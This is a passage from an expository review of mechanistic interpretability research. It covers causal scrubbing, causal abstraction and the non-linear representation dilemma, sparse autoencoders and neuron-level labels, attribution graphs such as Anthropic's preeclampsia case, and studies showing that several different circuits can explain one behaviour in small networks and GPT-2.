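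The full method makes as many replacements as the hypothesis allows in a single run. It starts at the output and works backwards. Each component with a role in the hypothesis gets its activation from a random input that agrees with the original on whatever the component supposedly represents. Components without a role get theirs from any random input. The method then repeats this for everything that feeds into the components that have a role. If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed model should on average perform as well as the original.

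Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The basic hypothesis was that three heads carry the answer, with two checking that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and the third checking that the nesting depth never falls below zero. When the researchers added detail about where the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance. It recovered 84% with detail about the third head instead, and 72% with both additions. The researchers also tested induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of its performance. Adding several more routes for the information raised the figure to 86%.

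Causal scrubbing can reject a hypothesis that omits a pathway the model relies on or misdescribes what a component represents, but only if the dataset contains inputs that expose the mistake. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the method cannot determine which one a component detects. It also cannot test a claim about inputs that share a property if the dataset contains only one such input. A vague hypothesis passes more easily than a detailed one because it permits fewer replacements.

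Causal scrubbing can also make an incomplete hypothesis look better than it is. If a hypothesis about indirect object identification (IOI) leaves out the negative name movers, scrubbing replaces their output with unrelated material. This stops those heads from lowering the correct name's score, which may hide damage that scrubbing does elsewhere in the model. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the result most.

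It is also unclear what a score of 72% means. The method allows only replacements that the hypothesis treats as exactly equivalent, yet in practice researchers accept hypotheses that lose some performance, and Redwood Research admits that this is inconsistent. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, including ones that do modular arithmetic, which seems compatible with Shlegeris's view.

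### Explanatory faithfulness

Both tests assume that there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that the world contains regularities, which are also present in training data, and that a network does well on new inputs to the extent that it has learned them. As it learns, it develops internal structure. They conclude that the network's computations over its learned representations already form an implicit explanation of its answers, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal version of this explanation for a given range of inputs the ur-explanation.

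They conjecture, as a further premise, that humans can understand such explanations. They also allow that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. There would still be something to extract in those cases, but it might be nearly as complicated as the network itself.

The definition of explanatory faithfulness uses the ur-explanation as its target. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a set of inputs D to the extent that, at each layer i, the intermediate state sᵢ that E specifies closely matches M's activations xᵢ. Behavioural faithfulness, like the F scores for circuits, concerns only outputs. For example, adding x, y and z from left to right is behaviourally equivalent to adding them from right to left, but only the first matches a network that computes x + y as an intermediate step.

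Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe mechanistic explanations as model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network's probabilities for the next token, not the surrounding software that samples tokens, runs tools or adds prompts. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, not to useful fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, so a correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough. A falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could disprove.

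Wang and colleagues' account of IOI does not fully meet the third condition because it leaves out the MLPs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that, under the first condition, a good explanation of a model may not explain a system built around it, especially one that runs the model in loops or combines several models.

The difficult part of their definition is "closely match". A state of the algorithm is something like "S = 3", while a state of the model is a long list of numbers. Comparing the two requires a map between them, and the definition does not limit how complicated that map can be.

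### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how much depends on the map. They prove that if it can be any reversible function within each layer, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The match is perfect for all swaps that use values arising from real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

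1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored, and they found no violations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

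The proof effectively turns the map into a lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can make each new coordinate identify the input completely and therefore determine the value of any variable in any algorithm. An interchange intervention then combines coordinates from different inputs, usually producing a combination that no real input produces. The researcher must convert this combination back into activations before the network can continue. The definition doesn't specify which activations to use, so the map can supply ones that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map could in this way make a network that computes x + y first appear to compute y + z first.

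The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared three kinds: no transformation, linear maps (essentially rotations), and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. One task was hierarchical equality, in which the network judges whether two pairs of items are alike in being the same or different. In a trained three-layer network, the linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at the first two, which seemed to show where the variables were. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps achieved an IIA of more than 80%.

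The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm being tested had one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The largest model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

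In the most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C are equality tests, and chose the algorithm each network would use. The first network computed "A and B" and "B and C", then joined them with "or". The second computed B and "A or C", then joined them with "and". At the second layer, linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the algorithm each network used, compared with about 75% for the other algorithm in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

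Learning a map did not always work. One algorithm for hierarchical equality stores the first item until the final step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map trained on 1.28 million examples. A non-linear map could fit the algorithm on 1,000 training examples, with an IIA above 99%. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to learn the function on the larger set.

A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, while one who allows any map learns little from a high score. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a middle ground. Causal scrubbing may face a similar problem. It lets researchers rewrite a model as any graph of computations that gives the same outputs on the dataset, and such a graph could include a complicated map and its inverse.

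### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes explanation trivial. In their view, a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, because the map would in principle let a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a true claim that a network implements an algorithm is not always a good explanation. If the aim were only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they say, it would be hard to see what more anyone could demand. Researchers, however, nearly always want to know what the network will do with untried inputs or after further training.

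One example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A map that follows the network's own encoding of sameness should still work with arrows, whereas one that works like a lookup table has no entry for them.

Some of Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even non-linear maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, non-linear maps still achieved perfect IIA, and linear maps achieved reasonably high IIA. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the spurious match from the more plausible one. However, Geiger and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that Sutter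 and colleagues could not learn the required maps. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first item, but most of the other maps could be learned and worked on held-out examples.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also see some merit in restricting the map to linear functions, because later layers can easily read information that is encoded linearly. In an earlier study of a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers found no match between the algorithm's variables and sets of neurons, but a rotation was enough to reveal one. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. This evidence counts against linearity only if a linear feature must be one-dimensional.

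Neither reply fully solves the problem. Linear maps identified the right algorithm in networks whose algorithm was known, but Sutter and colleagues had trained those networks to store the algorithm's variables in particular neurons, where a simple map was bound to find them. A network that learns a task by itself may not store its variables this way. The non-linear maps in the same experiment matched both algorithms on held-out examples, so success on more inputs of the same kind does not show which algorithm a network uses. The test with new names was harder, but it distinguished a trained model from a random one, which is easier than distinguishing two algorithms in a trained model.

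A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is weak evidence about a model's algorithm unless the researcher also reports how complex the map was, how well the same search did on an untrained copy of the model, and whether the map still worked on different kinds of input.

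## What an explanation by features must show

Many explanations of a model's output attribute it to an active feature without describing an algorithm. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the details of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances, and the researchers traced this choice to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can affect sight. Saying that a model gave an answer because a feature was active involves several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

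### From decodable information to a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate these claims by comparing research on networks with research on brains. The weakest claim is that a researcher can decode the information, here that the patient may have preeclampsia, from the activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, and a still stronger one is that the feature plays the role its label suggests. A full mechanism also requires the components' roles to fit together.

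A system can encode information without using it. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing or changing it and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

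Showing that a feature affects the output doesn't establish what role it plays. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers immediately, yet birds that lose the region permanently soon recover. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, which makes the region look more important to singing than it is. In artificial neural networks, self-repair can make an ablated component look less important than it is by hiding what it was doing. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what operation they think a component performs and to work out in advance which quantities should change, where, and which should stay roughly the same.

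Their example of organisation comes from mice preparing to make a movement after a delay. Activity in a motor region of both hemispheres predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not returned by the end of the delay. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, so silencing only one side could have made that side look dispensable.

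Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode information about an animal's task after excluding every neuron that is individually selective for it, so a study of single neurons would miss much of that information. But in some image networks, changing a single unit changes the output as expected from the unit's label. The right unit may also differ between levels of description, because a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same over training while the components implementing it change.

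These principles sort evidence by the claim it supports, but they don't specify how much evidence each claim needs. That amount depends partly on the method used to find the features.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that a researcher trains to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. For an activation x, the encoder and decoder compute

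f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f usually has more entries than x. The function σ allows no negative values and leaves most entries at zero. Each entry is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in reconstructing x, and S is a penalty that rises as f becomes less sparse. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The researcher then reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly, labels the latent, for example "preeclampsia", and calls it a feature. The part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no label.

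A transcoder is similar in structure to an autoencoder, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore approximate a step of computation, while an autoencoder's features describe a state. This makes transcoders convenient for tracing circuits. But a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs while computing them differently, just as two different algorithms for adding three numbers can always give the same total.

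Explaining a model in terms of its neurons doesn't require a second network. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and the leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A model can do this with little interference if only a few features are active at a time.

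### Testing a label

A label can describe what activates a feature or what the feature does to the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. The two descriptions can differ. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds the token "John" when the prompt is about either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

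A label for what activates a feature should be specific, meaning the feature fires only when the label applies, and sensitive, meaning the feature fires whenever the label applies. Reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly checks specificity only for strong activations. It cannot reveal poor sensitivity, because the researcher never sees texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

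In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model. Another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

That figure combines both kinds of error, so it is weaker evidence of sensitivity than it may seem. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and its description is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The description then fits 95 of the firing passages and 495 of the other 9,900. Specificity is 95%, but sensitivity is only 16%, because the neuron fires in just 95 of the 590 passages that fit its description. Actual sensitivity depends on how often each neuron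 fires and which errors the judge makes. Random text is also an easy contrast, so a label such as "preeclampsia" needs testing against passages about other complications of pregnancy.

Tigges and colleagues went further by using descriptions to replace neurons. They ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model simulated token by token from the description alone. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Simulation is a harder test than detection because the description has to convey when the neuron fires and how strongly, well enough for the rest of the model to use the simulated activations.

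The remaining test is whether changing a feature changes the output as its label implies. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as methods that need training. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a neuron can be effective for steering a behaviour even if it is mediocre at detecting the corresponding content.

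### Attribution graphs

Labeling individual features explains little about how they work together on a prompt. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to try to show this.

Researchers first train cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Researchers then replace the model's MLPs with these features to build a replacement model, which only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, Anthropic's best replacement had the same top next-token prediction as the original only about half the time.

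The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt. They run the original model, record where its attention heads attended and how it rescaled its activations, and hold both fixed in the copy. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term, the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This agreement is no evidence for the explanation, because the error terms supply whatever the features leave out.

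With attention and rescaling fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple addition. The input to a feature t is

Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + bₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, wₛₜ measures how strongly its output reaches t along all paths, and bₜ is a constant. The edge from s to t has weight aₛwₛₜ. Suppose a preeclampsia feature receives 4 from a feature for high blood pressure, 3 from one for pregnancy and 1 from an error term. The two features then account for seven-eighths of the total it receives. Since contributions vary in size and can oppose one another, it may be better to think of a feature as a reason with a certain strength than as a switch.

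The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Researchers discard nodes with little influence on the output and group features that seem to play the same role. Finally, they suppress or strengthen features in the original model to test whether its output changes as they would expect from the graph.

A graph built with frozen attention does not explain why heads attend where they do. In the "Mary" example, this omission matters because, in Wang and colleagues' account, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend. The graph could show information about "Mary" reaching the output, but it would leave out why the name movers attended to "Mary" and not "John", which is most of the explanation. The graph also does not show where its error terms come from. Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them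 satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The preeclampsia case

The medical prompt was one of the successes. It described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, but did not mention preeclampsia. In the graph, features for these findings fed into preeclampsia features, which fed into features for other signs of the disorder, including visual disturbances. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active.

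When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model recommended asking about decreased appetite instead. That question makes sense if the patient has gallbladder disease, which would also explain the abdominal pain, so the model behaved as though it had switched from one diagnosis to another. This is better evidence than a mere change of answer, because inhibition that simply damaged the model might have produced nonsense or an unrelated symptom.

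In Hu and colleagues' terms, the experiment establishes that the model used the features on this prompt and gives good support to their stated role, but does not fully settle it. Features that represented dangerous complications of pregnancy in general, or a learned association between high blood pressure in pregnancy and eye symptoms, might have produced the same switch. These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the features represent the diagnosis, inhibiting them should also change the treatment the model recommends, and activating them for a suitable patient should bring up other signs of preeclampsia as well as visual disturbances.

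The experiment also doesn't show what happens with other patients. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that language models produce outputs through coalitions of parallel mechanisms, and that several coalitions may each be enough for a task. The preeclampsia features could therefore be the basis for this answer but contribute little when a doctor words the case differently. A graph can support the explanation of one recommendation without giving the doctor a way to judge how far to trust the next.

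### Features that depend on the dictionary

A different autoencoder might divide the same activations into different features. Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning units that form a unique and complete set and cannot be broken down further. They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two trained on a larger model, Gemma 2.

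Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information altogether. Others made it worse because they duplicated something the smaller one already represented. Replacing the smaller autoencoder's matching latents with these, instead of adding them, removed the duplication. In practice, the researchers sorted the latents into the two groups by whether their directions closely resembled any direction in the smaller autoencoder.

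A larger dictionary can also combine features that a smaller one keeps apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with nine latents can use one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

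To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to yield canonical units, and suggested trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

If changing a direction changes the output as predicted, as in an intervention like the one on the preeclampsia features, the direction matters whatever other dictionaries contain. But the result does undermine the further claim that the feature is a natural part of the model, because "the Einstein feature was active" and "the scientist, Germany and fame features were active" could be two descriptions of the same activity. The experiments varied the size of the dictionary, but Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual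 features can also change between training runs, while the subspaces they occupy (the sets of directions they span together) remain reproducible. An explanation that cites a subspace may therefore be more stable than one that cites a single latent.

Sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models with random weights often produced features that scored about as well on automated interpretability and reconstruction as features from trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network's activations depend on its input, so a latent can respond consistently to a particular word though the network has learned nothing about it. With many thousands of latents, some will also fit a label by chance.

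These results mean that a good label and an accurate reconstruction are evidence of learned computation only if the same method does worse on a randomised copy of the model. The results matter less for features that pass a causal test. A random network cannot make a competent diagnosis, so intervening on its features could not reproduce the change from visual disturbances to decreased appetite.

### The case for ordinary neurons

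If dictionaries introduce these problems, researchers might do better to study neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported in January 2026 that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cars and cats. He now thinks it detects a V shape that they share.

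Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on the weakest activation he includes and on what he counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as orderly growth from one job into related ones. Someone who wanted a label to predict new activations might still count two jobs, because nobody could infer "do it yourself" from "iy" alone.

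Tigges and colleagues make the idea easier to test by examining which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later ones use it. Most neurons had either one computational role or one role with far more causal weight than the others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. That figure is an average, so the loss could have risen much more on a few outputs. The averages used to score circuits have the same limitation.

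Shone and Dunlap add support from neurons' outputs. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile readable neurons with the earlier theory. Linsefors expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need learned directions to read the residual stream.

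*Media Monitor* reports that three other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Tigges and colleagues published their measurements after these reactions, and the measurements address Potts's criticism better than they address Hilton's objection about scale.

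The choice of text matters as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results rest on and proposes testing the methods on novel patterns, gibberish, unusual tokens, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both requests are reasonable if the goal is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, because a description that works on ordinary text may fail where a model behaves strangely.

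The most specific criticism concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left intact a shared expert, a block that processes every token. Counting it raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together gives a fairer estimate, 12%, for the same rise in loss.

inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models. Within each of the four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 neurons per token. Many of these will be irrelevant to any particular question, and an attribution method could discard them. But even 286,000 accurate labels would not explain why the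 model chose one word over another without an account of how the neurons that mattered worked together.

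## When several explanations of one behaviour are all sufficient

Researchers usually speak of *the* circuit for a task, but good searches often find different ones. EAP-IG and RelP selected largely different nodes for the same tasks, and Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to match two algorithms to one network. If several explanations pass every test, either an explanation can be sufficient without being the only one, or none of them is sufficient.

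### The argument for uniqueness

The case for requiring uniqueness runs as follows:

1. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible, so at most one is true.
2. Both pass every test that researchers apply.
3. Passing the tests therefore does not show which one is true.
4. An explanation is sufficient only if the evidence shows that it is true.
5. So neither explanation is sufficient.

The reasoning is valid, but each premise can be false. The explanations may be compatible, perhaps because they describe different parts of one computation. A further test may distinguish between them. Or the purpose of the explanation may not require knowing which one is true.

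Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, designed a study to make the first premise hold. They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This excludes harmless differences, such as one explanation describing heads and another describing neurons. They borrow the word "identifiable" from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data could in principle single out one value for it. Counting explanations as incompatible because they differ about location is debatable, since a network could store the same variable in two places and both explanations would then be true.

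### Searching a small network exhaustively

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every subgraph as a separate network, and 85 of these circuits made no errors. When they interpreted each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

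A neuron whose activation is A + B, where A and B are binary inputs, can be read in two ways. Its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. With a threshold of 0.5 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a threshold of 1.5 it is an AND gate. The rest of the circuit may rule out one reading. If it doesn't, the two labels conflict only because each leaves out part of what the neuron does.

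The researchers also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Across these two algorithms, they found 159 placements in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, with at least one for each.

As the networks' hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

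These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Every working subgraph counts as a separate explanation, so adding one harmless connection to a circuit creates another. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so even testing all of them is a small test. The two algorithms with perfect IIA are harder to dismiss, because they passed a test of the network's internal states as well as its outputs.

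### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in the language model GPT-2 small. Its search gives every edge in the model an adjustable score and optimises all the scores together. It rewards a subgraph for choosing the right name when every other edge carries zero, for having few edges, and for being necessary, meaning that the model fails without it. Each run after the first also penalises edges used in earlier runs.

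For indirect object identification (IOI), this produced two subgraphs, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Each preferred the right name on 100% of the test sentences. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in either one. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random subgraphs of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. The subgraphs differ mainly in how they connect components. The components themselves overlap by 64.2%, partly because each subgraph uses about 70% of the model's components.

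The researchers then ran the search twenty times. The circuits averaged about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in every run. This overlap is less strikingly small than it looks, because the set of edges common to all runs can only shrink as runs are added, and runs that chose edges at random would have shared practically none. The common edges also matter, since a subgraph of 11 edges, built by intersecting circuits from separate runs, still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

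An exhaustive search within those 11 edges found a subgraph of only three that was right 86.7% of the time. These three edges form a chain in which the input feeds the first MLP, the MLP supplies what head 10.7 copies, and head 10.7 writes to the output.

Head 10.7 is an unexpected part of a circuit that outputs "Mary", because in Wang and colleagues' account it is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The three-edge subgraph probably works because "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once. The subgraph gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head presumably attends to every position equally and lowers the logit of "John" more. In the full model, the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer. If this reading is correct, the three edges can do the task but do not explain why GPT-2 outputs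 "Mary".

Chen and colleagues use the three edges to argue that the model has no indispensable core. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. In a chain, cutting one link should do as much damage as cutting two, so these edges must also matter through other routes. Searches that excluded all three edges failed on the whole task, but succeeded when the researchers separated the sentences by the order of the names.

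### The proof that low-overlap circuits exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect such pairs. They assume each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores on the test prompts, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If the range of possible sums is divided into cells of width δ and there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, and their effects differ by at most δ on every score. If one cell contains enough circuits, some pair in it will have few edges in common.

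The number of cells is at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

Here s is the number of edges in each circuit, B is the largest contribution an edge can make to a score, and D is the number of scores to match (the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt).

The proof ignores the model's rescaling steps, sets removed edges to zero, and treats contributions as approximately additive. It also assumes that the model's preferred answer leads by some margin γ on every prompt, and that every circuit's scores stay within γ/2 of the full model's. This last assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. The counting alone shows that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but not that they agree with the model, so they could share the same wrong answers.

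The counting argument also works only for a limited number of scores. The proof uses a coarse graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 edges, and therefore at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. K is at least 2ᴰ, so the guarantee lapses once the circuits have to match on 156 scores, which can mean as few as 156 prompts. The finer graph in the experiments would allow more prompts, but the number of cells still at least doubles with every extra score. Chen and colleagues attribute non-uniqueness to superposition, but the proof requires only additive contributions, not features with overlapping directions. The proof shows one way that several circuits could arise, and the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

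### What could do the task and what does it

Chen and colleagues say that their circuits differ from backup heads, which take over only after an ablation, because the circuits are already active when the model runs normally. But the search optimised thousands of edges for success in a model where more than 96% of the connections carried zero, so it may have assembled solutions from GPT-2's parts that GPT-2 itself does not use.

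Their own results support the objection. When they removed A from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below chance, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. If B were a second working mechanism, the model should have been able to use it instead. Either the 96 edges B shares with A are vital to B, or the rest of the model prevents B from working. A and B are therefore unlike the two circuits joined by an OR in Wang and colleagues' imaginary model.

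The test was also lenient. The researchers kept only sentences that GPT-2 gets right, and accuracy measures only which of the two names ranks higher. So a circuit could pass without reproducing the model's errors or how strongly it favours one name over the other.

Still, the objection doesn't explain everything, because other methods also give varying circuits under milder ablations. ACDC, for example, removes edges one at a time if their removal barely changes the output. Chen and colleagues varied only the order in which ACDC examined the heads within a layer. The runs disagreed much less under the milder ablation, where removed edges carried values from altered prompts, but they still shared only 174 of 608 edges. With zeros, they shared 302 of 6,951.

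How much the circuits differ also depends on what the search rewards. With the edge pruning method, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the search rewarded only choosing the right name, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution. The second target seems fairer, because an explanation of GPT-2's behaviour should account for more than one preference between two names. Part of the apparent plurality came from a target that required too little of the circuits. Chen and colleagues instead conclude that the second target makes the method look more stable than it is.

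### Many circuits that may share a mechanism

Different circuits might also describe the same mechanism, which would undermine the first premise of the uniqueness argument. Makou and colleagues argue for this using a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training text, plus a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

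Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on other bands. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions improved performance on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. The circuits had looked specialised because those for rare words were usually larger, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (38.5% compared with 36.6% in Pythia-1.4B).

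The common structure included more than the edges that every search found. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that appeared in all five conditions kept only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy. Including edges that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model except the smallest. Apparently, several edges were equivalent at many points in the circuit, and the searches did not always select the same one.

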